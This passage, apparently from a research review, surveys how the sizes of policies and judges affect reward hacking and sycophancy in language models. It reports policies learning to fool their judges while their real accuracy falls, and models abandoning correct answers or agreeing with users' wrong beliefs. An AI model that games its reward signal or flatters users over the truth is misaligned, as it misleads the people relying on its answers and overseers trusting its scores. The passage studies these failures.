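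Wang tracked the fooled fraction, which is the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, divided by the share it rejected at the start. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. A judge that accepted 27% of wrong answers at first and 86% later has a fooled fraction of about 0.81, because its acceptance rate rose by 59 of a possible 73 percentage points.

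He compared two pairings that should behave differently under the two explanations:

| | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 1.5B policy, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's size relative to the policy | 6.3 times | 4.9 times |
| Step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.3 | 17 | 45 |
| KL divergence at that step | 5.0–7.3 nats | 13.5–15.8 nats |
| Fooled fraction late in training | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The 3B judge had a larger advantage over its policy than the 7B judge did, both in size and in measured skill, yet its policy fooled it in less than half as many steps. If the gap determined the outcome, fooling the 3B judge should have taken at least as long. The KL measurements, which cover only two of the four runs with the 7B judge, show that the difference wasn't just because one policy changed faster per step.

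This favors the judge's own accuracy as the explanation, but Wang cautions that his 12 pairings can't formally separate the two explanations. The results for policy size were also mixed. Under the 7B judge, the larger policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 sooner, but the policies didn't differ clearly in the steps or KL needed to reach 0.3. Under the 3B judge, the larger policy took longer to reach 0.3.

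Only one judge, a 0.6B model paired with the 1.5B policy, was smaller than its policy. Wang found no sign that the size difference made this judge easier to fool. But the judge came from a newer model family and solved the math problems about as well as the policy, so this result is weak evidence about what happens when a policy is much more capable than its judge.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how easily a judge is fooled, because its model family also matters. Within each of three families, the larger judge ended up with a lower fooled fraction. Yet among judges of 7B to 8B parameters, the fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

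Wang's experiments can't show when true quality peaks, because the policies hardly improved. Average accuracy on new problems rose by at most 4 percentage points under every judge. When he rewarded the 1.5B policy for correct answers instead, it gained about 5 points, so the lack of progress was at least partly due to the judges.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tuned a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The policy started out slightly less capable than the judge on these problems but soon overtook it. Its accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward from the judge kept increasing.

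The fall came sooner when the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The judge's size stayed the same, so comparing models by size would not have revealed this difference.

A reward model much smaller than the policy can still be useful. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports using a 1B reward model to tune a 6.9B policy to summarize Reddit posts. The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, rose from 46% to 87%. This was a single run, and it doesn't show how much further tuning could have gone before quality fell.

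### When a small model supervises a larger one

Researchers also study size gaps between models without tuning a policy against a reward model. In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model labels examples and a larger model learns from those labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) introduced this setup as a stand-in for humans supervising models more capable than they are.

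The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered. Suppose the small model is 60% accurate, and the large model would be 90% accurate if trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. If it copied the small model exactly, it would recover none.

The large models almost always outperformed their supervisors. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. But when training a ChatGPT reward model, the large model usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%, even if the supervisor was not much smaller.

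With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less on chess puzzles.

In the reward-modeling experiments, accuracy typically rose throughout training when the two models were close in size. When they differed greatly in size, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training examples once. Burns and colleagues attribute the fall to the student learning the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

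This hump resembles overoptimization but has a different cause. Burns and colleagues did not study the reinforcement learning step, so their students learned from fixed data, as a policy does in ordinary DPO, and never searched for overrated answers. Larger students were also less likely than smaller ones to repeat their supervisor's mistakes. That is reassuring for training on fixed labels, but less so for reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for exploiting such mistakes.

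Later theoretical work also gives reasons not to train too long on weak labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the quality of the weak model and the training objective. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that a moderate number of weak labels can work better than a very large number, even when the student has more capacity than its supervisor. It cites experiments on language models in which adding more weak labels eventually eliminated the benefit, despite a large gap in capacity.

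The effect of a small supervisor also depends on which skill researchers measure. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varied the sizes of both models in pretraining, where the student learns partly from the teacher's predictions of the next word. Smaller teachers improved larger students' accuracy on later tasks and their predictions of unfamiliar kinds of text. But an 8B student got worse at predicting text like its training data with every smaller teacher the researchers tried.

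## Do larger policies become more sycophantic?

Two early studies found that larger models side with the user more often on questions of opinion, but a rerun on another company's models found no such trend. Newer work on questions of fact mostly finds that larger tuned models give up correct answers less often. The results differ partly because researchers measured different things, and a model can become more agreeable about opinions and firmer about facts as it grows.

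Most of these studies also can't separate the effect of size from the effect of tuning. Size changes the side effect of tuning only if the same tuning shifts a large policy more or less than a small one. To show that, researchers need to compare the base and tuned versions of a model at each of several sizes.

### Siding with the user's opinion

The question sets that Perez and colleagues published in 2022 came from a study of Anthropic models with up to 52B parameters. Wei and colleagues write in one passage that RLHF increased sycophancy in that study, and in another that sycophancy grew with model size and that RLHF did not reduce it and sometimes increased it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, write that the large pretrained models already agreed with the user and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it.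 The last two accounts are roughly consistent, with size having a clear effect and tuning a small or inconsistent one.

Wei and colleagues then tried the same questions on Google's PaLM models, with 8B, 62B and 540B parameters, and on Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many language tasks phrased as instructions, without preference comparisons, so the experiment can't show what preference tuning does.

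The three question sets came from a survey of language-technology researchers, a survey of philosophers and a quiz about political views. In each prompt, the user describes themselves, reveals an opinion or a political leaning, and asks the model to pick an answer. The researchers counted how many of 1,000 answers per set matched the user's view. When they removed the user's opinion from the prompts, the models did not favor the answers that would have matched it, so the agreement was a response to the user.

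Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8B base model to the 62B one, and by a further 10.0% from 62B to 540B. Instruction tuning raised it at every size, by an average of 26.0% for the 8B model.

The main text doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Suppose the 8B base model matched the user half the time. The 62B and 540B models would then be at about 70% and 80% if the increases are percentage points, but only 60% and 66% if they are relative. Either way, the increase in log-odds from 62B to 540B would be about two-thirds of the increase from 8B to 62B, though each step made the model roughly eight times larger, so the effect of size was weakening.

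The text gives the size of the gain from tuning only for the 8B model. If that gain is 26 percentage points, a 540B model already near 80% could not have gained as much, so a smaller gain there would not mean that tuning affected it less. The study therefore shows an effect of size and an effect of instruction tuning, but not whether one depends on the other.

Wei and colleagues saw no obvious reason why scaling should increase agreement with users. They suggest in a footnote that larger models may be better at identifying which option matches the user's opinion. If a user says they disagree with the claim that most research in their field is on the wrong track, a model has to connect that statement to the option "Disagree" before it can side with them. A small model might score near 50% because it fails to make that connection.

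OpenAI's base models also did not become more sycophantic with size. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist reran the language-research questions on them and, according to Yao, Parihar and colleagues, found them not sycophantic or only very slightly so. The largest original GPT-3 base model matched the user about 54% of the time. Only some of the tuned models clearly agreed with users.

A researcher on the Anthropic study suggested that the gap might come from the two analyses counting agreement differently. A model that gives the agreeing answer a probability of 51% on every question has an average probability of agreeing of 51%, but it scores 100% if researchers count the questions on which agreement is the more likely answer. However, a recount using the second method gave very similar results. Changing the end of the prompt to match Anthropic's format moved the GPT-3 figure only to about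 57%.

Two families of base models agreed with users more as they grew and one didn't, which suggests that something other than parameter count, perhaps the pretraining text, caused the difference. The effects of tuning also varied, since one of OpenAI's tuned models was much less sycophantic than its successor, though both were the same size as the largest GPT-3.

### Holding on to a correct answer

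Larger size did not prevent sycophancy when Wei and colleagues tested Flan-PaLM models on false sums. Without a user opinion, every model except the smallest rejected absurd sums close to 100% of the time. When a user claiming to be a mathematics professor endorsed the sum, models of all sizes tended to agree. The team then fine-tuned the models on statements whose truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. This restored the larger models to near-perfect accuracy, but the 8B model began to agree with the false sums every time.

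Other results from that period were also mixed. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) lists several. Anagnostidis and Bulian found in 2024 that explanations attached to an answer swayed larger Llama 2 chat models more easily, while Çelebi and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models within a family were better at resisting a false expert claim.

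SYCON-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, pressures a model over several turns of conversation and measures how soon it gives in and how often it changes its position. According to Yao, Parihar and colleagues, its results for 17 models show that larger models resist pressure better and that alignment tuning makes sycophancy worse. De Marez and colleagues don't contradict the finding on size, but they read the benchmark's comparison of base and tuned models in three families as showing no clear effect of tuning.

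Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models on about 42,600 factual questions, first with no opinion in the prompt and then with a correct or incorrect one. They separated four kinds of change that a single flip rate would combine. The percentages below are averages over question topics and over all the models:

| The model's first answer | The user suggests | The model's second answer | Share | Trend with size |
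|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A wrong answer | Wrong | 19.5% | Falls |
| Correct | The correct answer | Wrong | 4.5% | Falls |
| Wrong | The correct answer | Correct | 52.8% | Rises in most families |
| Wrong | A wrong answer | Correct | 9.6% | No consistent trend |

Larger models were better at ignoring a wrong suggestion when they already had the right answer, but no better at finding the right answer for themselves after getting it wrong. Most of the improvement with size came between 1B and 10B parameters, after which the trends leveled off.

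Every model in this study was already instruction-tuned, so the study shows an effect of size among tuned models but doesn't show what tuning added. The sizes within a family also came from different releases. For example, the 1B, 8B and 70B Llama models come from Llama 3.2, 3.1 and 3.3 respectively, and their developer may have tuned them differently.

The wording of the suggestion also had a large effect. The strongest framing presented the wrong answer as the view of both the user and the model, and included the question "What do we think the answer is?" It lowered average accuracy from about 57% to 28%. The next strongest, which attributed the answer to an expert, lowered it by 16 points. Seo and colleagues caution that the shared framing may change the task, because the model might treat it as a scenario to continue.

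Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, used a different kind of pressure. After a model answers a trivia question, the user objects by expressing plain doubt, appealing to an expert or to other people, or expressing disappointment. The flip rate is the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The last column is explained below.

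| Model | Flip rate | Recovery rate | Readability of capitulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.7% | 13.3% | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 0.569 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 17.8% | 0.655 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 0.710 |

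Flip rates rise and then fall with size in both families. The smallest Qwen model flipped slightly less often than the 7B one, but it answered far fewer questions correctly, and those correct answers may have been the easiest to maintain. Flip rates also differ more between families than between neighboring sizes. Llama 8B flipped 31.9% of the time and Qwen 7B only 18.3%, a wider gap than the one between Qwen 3B and Qwen 14B.

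Which kind of pressure works better also depends on the model family. In Qwen 7B, 49 questions flipped only under plain doubt and 15 only under an emotional appeal. In Llama 8B, the counts were 19 and 45. A benchmark that used only one kind of pressure would give a misleading comparison of the families.

Recovery improves steadily with size here, whereas Seo and colleagues found no trend in self-correction. In their test, the user proposes another wrong answer, which doesn't help the model find the right one. Here, the user correctly objects to a wrong answer, and a more knowledgeable model can use that hint to look for a better one.

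### A threshold inside the model

Aamir and Bin Adil also looked for capitulation in the models' internal activity. They took the average difference between a model's activity just before it gave in and just before it held firm on the same question, and used this as a candidate "direction". Its readability is the chance that a random case of giving in scores higher along the direction than a random case of holding firm. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and they decided in advance that a usable direction needed at least 0.70.

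No model below 7B reached that bar, but all three models of 7B or more did. In Qwen 7B, removing the direction from the model's activity cut the flip rate from 17.8% to 13.0%. In Llama 8B, which had barely passed, removing the direction had no detectable effect. The researchers did not run the test on Qwen 14B.

This threshold concerns what researchers can read from a model, and the model's behavior shows no matching jump. In Qwen, flip rates fell from 23.7% to 18.3% to 15.1% between 3B and 14B, while readability rose from 0.617 to 0.778 and then slipped back. In Llama, readability rose gradually across all three sizes and happened to cross the chosen cutoff between 3B and 8B. The study covers only tuned models, so it also leaves open whether tuning created the direction.

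Many of the differences between sizes are small compared with the measurement error. Aamir and Bin Adil found that running the same model in reduced numerical precision, a common way to save memory, changed about one outcome label in ten, so they used full precision throughout. The language model that graded the answers agreed with a human on 81% of the cases they checked.

### Why an answer-change rate mixes two things

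A model changes its answer when the user's pressure outweighs its preference for that answer, so a low flip rate could mean either that the user's claim had little influence or that the model strongly preferred its original answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues measured the claim's influence and the model's initial preference separately, using multiple-choice questions with up to four options.

They read the probabilities that a model gave to each option, once without any suggestion and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The *gap* is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, measured in log-odds. The *push* is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

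push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model can switch to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. This is the same arithmetic as in the earlier log-odds model, except that the push now comes from a sentence in the prompt instead of tuning.

Suppose a base model's correct answer leads by 2 and a user's suggestion pushes against it by 2.5, so the model switches. After tuning, the correct answer leads by 8 and the same suggestion pushes against it by 4, so the model keeps its answer. The tuned model has a lower flip rate even though the suggestion influenced it more. These numbers are invented, but similar patterns appeared in the real models.

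The team tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions) from five lines of models with 7B to 8B parameters: OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which is built on the Llama base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They ran each one on four question sets. Tuning made the models much firmer in their answers, multiplying the typical lead of the preferred answer by 2 to 20, depending on the model and the questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, changed by only a few points.

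To compare models fairly, the team divided the questions that each model answered correctly into five groups, from the most loosely held answers to the firmest. Within a model, the lead grew several-fold from the loosest group to the firmest, while the push from "I think the answer is X" varied by at most a factor of two or three, so the flip rate fell steeply. Most of the difference between two models' overall flip rates came from the difference in their leads.

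The base models already gave more weight to some sources than others. A professor's claim moved them more than that of a stranger known to be nearly always wrong, and a user's insistence moved them more than a hedged guess. Across ten such comparisons on every question set, the direction was the same in the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases. Tuning changed the size of these differences in ways that depended on the developer's recipe. OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral gave the professor and the user much more weight after tuning, while the Llama line changed little from its base model.

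Some of the shift in the models' answers has little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any option, but it shifted answers 50% to 100% as much as a professor's statement did. Any test that names an option in the prompt includes this effect.

The result was different in conversation, when the user replied to a model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models abandoned no more than 20% of their answers in almost every group. Tuned models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. At every level of firmness, each tuned model abandoned more answers than its base model did.

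Naming an alternative answer was more damaging. Tuned models followed the sentence "I think the answer is X" on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew when it appeared in the prompt before they had answered, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. Firmness hardly mattered any more for OLMo-2, Mistral Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct, but Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

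Yao, Parihar and colleagues conclude that models learn to defer to claims in the prompt during pretraining, and to capitulate in conversation during later training. It isn't clear that preference tuning causes the capitulation. In Tülu 3, capitulation was highest after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO lowered it, as Yang and colleagues also found. In OLMo-2, it grew at every stage.

Base models are difficult to test in conversation because they aren't trained for it. The team had to exclude the OLMo-2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. They also cite Genadi and colleagues, who found in 2026 that base models with 3B to 4B parameters abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. The amount of capitulation attributed to tuning therefore depends on how researchers question the base model.

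### What size adds to firmness and influence

Yao, Parihar and colleagues repeated the single-prompt test on larger models, using only MMLU. They compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and four sizes of Qwen2.5 (from 7B to 72B), each in a base and a tuned version. The base models' leads stayed between 2 and 5 at every size. Tuning made models firmer at every size. The 70B Llama base model was less firm than the tuned 8B version, with a typical lead of 3.5 against 5.0.

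The user's influence did not shrink with model size. "I think the answer is X" shifted the Llama models by 2 to 4 at both sizes, and the Qwen base models by 1.4 to 2.8 at every size. Among the tuned Qwen models, the largest shifts were at 32B and 72B. Judged only by influence, the larger tuned models would look no less sycophantic than the smaller ones.

Size did change how much each source influenced the answer. In the smaller models, the user's opinion moved the answer slightly more than a professor's statement did, but the professor's statement gained influence in the larger ones. In tuned Qwen models, the user's advantage of 0.25 at 7B became a disadvantage of 1.8 at 72B. The base models shifted the same way, so pretraining probably produced this change. Larger tuned models also discounted a source described as nearly always wrong. The discount was 0.2 in the 7B Qwen model and between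 3.6 and 4.3 in the three larger ones. Larger models may therefore defer to users just as readily overall, but better distinguish users who are likely to be right from those who aren't.

The size comparison doesn't include the conversation test, where tuning had its clearest harmful effect, so the study can't show whether that effect grows or shrinks in larger models.

### Does tuning do more in a larger model?

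De Marez and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether model size changes how tuning affects factual sycophancy. They tested 56 models with 0.3B to 32B parameters, including 23 pairs of a base model and its tuned version. Each question offered the correct answer and one plausible wrong one, and they kept only the questions on which the model preferred the correct answer without pressure.

They then added one of 13 pieces of text to the prompt. Eight endorsed the wrong answer and five were controls, such as a user who mentions being a professor but takes no position. The controls flipped fewer than 1% of answers. An expert's endorsement flipped 55%, and a user's own belief flipped between 17% and 47%, depending on how sure the user claimed to be. For each model, the researchers recorded the flip rate under the pressure that worked best on it.

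The tuned version was more robust than its base model in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4B parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Above 7B, tuning usually made models more robust. Below 7B, it could help or hurt. The worst-case flip rate typically rose by about 42 percentage points in the small models that tuning hurt and fell by about 9 points in those it helped.

This is a reversal of sign with size, which sliding or stretching a curve can't produce. The researchers separated firmness from influence to find out where it came from, much as Yao's team did. Comparing the smallest model in each family with the largest, they measured the change in each quantity. Positive numbers favor the correct answer:

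| Effect of going from the smallest to the largest model | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the correct answer's lead before pressure | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Change due to how far pressure moves the model | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Change in the lead left after pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |

These are medians, so the first two rows don't add up to the third. Larger base models held the correct answer more firmly, but pressure also moved them slightly further. Among tuned models, firmness increased 2.7 times as fast with size, and pressure moved the larger ones less.

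In the smallest tuned models, firmness rose only modestly and pressure moved the models further relative to their usual range of leads, so tuning often brought no net benefit. In simulated flip rates with the base and tuned models' averages made equal on both quantities, the interaction between size and tuning shrank by about 80%. The reversal can therefore come from two quantities that change with size until their combined effect crosses the point at which an answer flips, without a separate mechanism that appears only in large models.

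Flip rates did not capture all of this. Among base models, they showed no significant trend with size, but the larger model ended up with a higher lead for the correct answer in 81% of paired observations. Many of those gains were too small, or on answers too far from the tipping point, to change the final choice.

Tuning helped mainly by making models firmer. It raised the typical lead of the correct answer by 10.75, while claims moved tuned models 2.67 further than they moved base models. Much of that 2.67 arose because tuned models have more extreme probabilities in general. After allowing for this, De Marez and colleagues found no reliable difference in how easily pressure moved base and tuned models. Yao's team likewise found that tuning makes models firmer without making the user less influential.

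De Marez's team found that larger base models were firmer, while Yao's found little change from 7B to 72B. De Marez's comparison included models as small as 0.3B, so most of the gain could come below 7B. That would reconcile the two results and fit the leveling-off that Seo and colleagues saw beyond 10B.

The 23 pairs still don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Each tuned model also went through supervised fine-tuning and possibly other steps, and a developer may not train every size the same way. The pairs show only the start and end of each side-effect curve, with no measure of how hard the policy was tuned in between. The base-to-tuned comparison also uses only 87 distinct questions, and all the tests apply pressure in a single prompt. Capitulation in conversation, where Yao's team found that tuning did the most harm, might depend on size differently.

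### How opinion agreement can rise while capitulation falls

A question of opinion has no correct answer for a model to hold firmly. If a model has no lean on a question, even a small push from the user decides the answer. On a question of fact, the same push has to overcome the model's knowledge, which usually grows with size. An invented pair of models shows what this does to the two measures:

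| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Push toward the user's view (log-odds) | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of agreeing on an opinion question | 73% | 88% |
| Lead of the correct answer on a factual question | 0.5 | 6 |
| Chance of giving the user's wrong answer | 62% | 2% |

The larger model agrees with the user's opinions more often than the smaller one but gives up far fewer correct answers, even though the user's push on it is twice as strong in both cases. If the push were 1 for both models, they would agree with the user's opinions equally often, as OpenAI's base models of different sizes roughly did, and the larger model would still give up fewer correct answers.

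This explanation fits most of the evidence, but researchers haven't tested it by measuring push and lead on both kinds of question across the same range of model sizes. The false sums are the hardest case for it. Flan-PaLM models of up to 540B parameters almost never accepted those sums on their own, but did when a supposed mathematics professor agreed with them. For the explanation to hold, either the push in that test was enormous, or the models' lead was modest despite their near-perfect accuracy.

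Developers also changed how they tune models between the two periods. Flan-PaLM learned from a fixed set of tasks, and Wei and colleagues suspect that none of them taught it to distinguish a user's opinion from an instruction. Newer models such as Tülu 3 go through supervised fine-tuning on conversations and then preference tuning. The five model families that Yao's team compared were similar in size, yet their tuned versions differed greatly in how much a professor's word swayed them and how often they gave in to an objection. Comparing a large model from 2022 with a larger one from 2026 therefore can't isolate the effect of size. Preference tuning can also make models more agreeable when the reward model favors agreement, and these comparisons can't show how much that contributed.

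A model with a large lead for a wrong answer is hard to correct, and Yao, Parihar and colleagues warn that a benchmark which rewards low flip rates will also reward this stubbornness. Developers sometimes retrain models to be less overconfident, but De Marez and colleagues point out that this could shrink the lead that protects correct answers from a user's pressure. Tests of accuracy and calibration would not detect this loss of protection.

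## Can a larger reward model remove a side effect that the preference labels favor?

A larger reward model probably cannot remove a side effect that annotators really do favor. It predicts their choices more accurately, which removes side effects caused by prediction errors. But if annotators tend to choose answers that agree with the user, a reward model that predicts their choices well will also give such answers higher scores. Researchers have only partly answered how much of a tuned policy's sycophancy comes from annotators' preferences and how much from the reward model's errors.

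### Misread labels and biased labels

Gao and colleagues do not model flaws in the labels themselves, and they call this omission the main limitation of their work. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Even a reward model that predicted the human feedback perfectly would have rewarded this trick, because it fooled the people giving the feedback.

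Sycophancy can come from the labels or from the reward model's misreading of them. Users are often right, so annotators who care only about accuracy will still choose many answers that agree with the user. A small reward model that can't check the facts may learn to reward agreement itself. Gao and colleagues call this pattern causal Goodhart, in which a feature and true quality share a common cause, so selecting for the feature doesn't improve quality. Here the common cause is that the user is right. A larger reward model that knows more can tell mistaken users from correct ones, so it has less need to rely on agreement. But if annotators choose agreeing answers even when the user is wrong, the labels themselves favor sycophancy, and a larger reward model has no misreading to correct.

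Suppose a policy agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time before tuning. Call the average score of its agreeing answers minus the average score of its correcting answers the reward gap, and suppose tuning adds three times this gap to the log-odds of agreeing. All the numbers here are invented:

| Situation | Gap in a perfect reading of the labels | Gap in a small reward model | Gap in a larger one | Agreement after tuning, small | Agreement after tuning, larger |
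|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators are neutral, but the small model mistakes agreement for quality | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73% | 31% |
| Annotators favor agreement, and the small model exaggerates this | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 73% | 53% |
| Annotators favor agreement, but the small model barely notices | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 25% | 42% |

With neutral annotators, enlarging the reward model can eventually bring agreement back to 20%. With annotators who favor agreement, even a reward model that learned the labels perfectly would give 45%. If a small model exaggerated their preference, enlarging it lowers agreement toward 45%, but if the small model missed the preference, enlarging it raises agreement. A small model can produce 73% agreement either with neutral annotators or by exaggerating a real preference, so testing only that model would not show which had happened.

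### What annotators choose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 of Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons to find out what annotators favor. GPT-4 labeled which answer in each pair was more truthful, more polite, more assertive and so on, for 23 features in total. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred. The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a 52B reward model trained on the same data.

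Other things being equal, annotators were more likely to choose the answer that better matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. This match was consistently among the most predictive features, though assertiveness sometimes mattered more. Annotators also favored more truthful answers. Even the largest effects changed the probability that an answer was chosen by only about 6 percentage points.

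Even a small preference in the labels can matter after tuning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that wins 56% of comparisons scores only 0.24 higher than the alternative. If tuning adds ten times that gap to the log-odds of agreeing with users, a policy that agreed half the time will agree 92% of the time.

A larger reward model could still help because annotators rewarded both truth and agreement. Recognizing that an answer is true takes much more knowledge than recognizing that it matches what the user wrote, so a small reward model may learn the preference for agreement and miss much of the preference for truth. In the forum-vote experiments in *WorldPM*, only the 72B reward model kept getting better at recognizing correct answers on every test, which is some evidence for this explanation.

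To test more directly what annotators do when truth and agreement conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. They graded the difficulty of each by the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, assigned to its being true. The easiest included "climate change is a hoax", and the hardest included the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. In each prompt, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The possible replies were a persuasive defense of the misconception, a correction with an explanation, and a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right."

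Crowdworkers compared the defense with the explained correction without looking anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the defense higher 45% of the time. It scored the defense above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions, though a bare correction is also less informative.

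The researchers deliberately made this test hard. They instructed a model to deceive subtly, sampled 4,096 defenses of each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They did not select the corrections this way. The 45% therefore describes how the reward model treats unusually persuasive falsehoods, which a heavily tuned policy might produce more often than an ordinary one.

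If annotators usually recognize easy falsehoods but miss hard ones, a larger reward model should learn to prefer corrections more reliably on easy questions and to predict the annotators' mistakes on hard ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that collecting more judgments from non-experts may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy. A larger reward model trained on the same judgments would have the same limitation.

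### Asking the reward model for the truth

Sharma and colleagues changed the reward model's preferences by changing only its prompt. They added an opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant promises to give them. They then compared the prompted and ordinary reward models by using each for best-of-n sampling from a policy instructed to defend misconceptions.

The prompted version selected truthful answers more often. Both versions had the same parameters, so the ordinary version must have had some ability to recognize truthful answers that its scores didn't fully reflect. Adding parameters would not fix that part of the problem, because the reward model had learned to score something other than truth.

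The gain was modest, however. Sharma and colleagues also simulated an ideal reward model that always picks a truthful answer if the policy has written one. On the hardest misconceptions, with 4,096 samples, the ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time and the ideal one about 25%. Changing the prompt left much of that gap, so a reward model that knows more might still do better. No reward model could avoid the remaining 25%, because in those cases the policy had written no truthful answer.

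### Two reward models, different side effects

Sharma and colleagues also tracked three forms of sycophancy during tuning. Feedback sycophancy means praising a text more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. Answer sycophancy means changing a factual answer to fit a belief the user tentatively states. Mimicry means repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, even though the model can correctly identify the poet.

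Feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. In an earlier run with a 52B policy and a 52B reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, and mimicry showed no clear trend. Both reward models were trained partly on the helpfulness data described above.

In a best-of-n test, the researchers sampled up to 32 answers (about 2.5 nats of KL) from a version of Claude 1.3 tuned only for helpfulness, and chose among them with the Claude 2 reward model. Stronger selection reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. Mimicry rose under reinforcement learning with the same reward model, but the starting policy and prompts were different.

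The two reward models differed in size, training data, and the policies they were used to tune, so we can't tell from these runs whether size caused the difference in their side effects. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed to it.

### What sets the direction of change

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which one reward model can raise a side effect in one policy and lower it in another. The derivation starts from the penalized optimum that also underlies DPO, in which tuning weights each answer by exp(t·r), where t = 1/β. A larger t means stronger tuning.

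Take a prompt in which the user is mistaken, and divide the policy's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Let W₁ be the average of exp(t·r) over the agreeing answers, and W₀ the average over the correcting answers, with both averages weighted by the starting policy's probabilities. Before normalization, tuning multiplies the total probability of agreeing by W₁ and of correcting by W₀. Therefore:

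odds of agreeing after tuning = odds before tuning × W₁/W₀

Taking logarithms gives the earlier log-odds model, with a push of ln(W₁/W₀).

Shapira and colleagues write the result as a covariance. Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one:

change in the share that agree = Cov(A, exp(t·r)) / average of exp(t·r)

Both the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's answers. The share rises exactly when agreeing answers have larger weights on average than the other answers. For best-of-n, the weight is n·u^(n−1), where u is an answer's rank by reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger selection therefore makes the policy more sycophantic if agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top of the ranking.

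When tuning is weak, the formula reduces to:

change ≈ t × s(1 − s) × reward gap

where s is the share of answers that agreed before tuning. With s at 20%, a gap of 0.4 and t at 0.1, agreement rises by about 0.6 percentage points. At any later stage, the slope of the curve follows the same rule, using the current policy's share and gap instead of the starting ones.

This could explain why mimicry moved in opposite directions in Anthropic's experiments. The covariance depends on which answers the starting policy writes, so two policies can respond differently to the same reward model. Sharma and colleagues do not identify the cause, and no one has tested the theory on their runs.

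### Where the two sizes enter

The policy's size affects s. A larger policy that knows the answer to a factual question rarely agrees with a mistaken user, so s(1 − s) is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this effectively eliminates the amplification, which is true of the change in percentage points under moderate tuning. But the log-odds still move by the full push, so a low starting rate delays the visible rise without preventing it, as with the apparent thresholds described earlier.

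The policy's size also affects W₁ and W₀, because these are averages over the answers the policy writes. A larger policy may write more persuasive defenses of a false belief, which raises W₁, and clearer corrections, which raises W₀. The theory doesn't predict which will rise faster.

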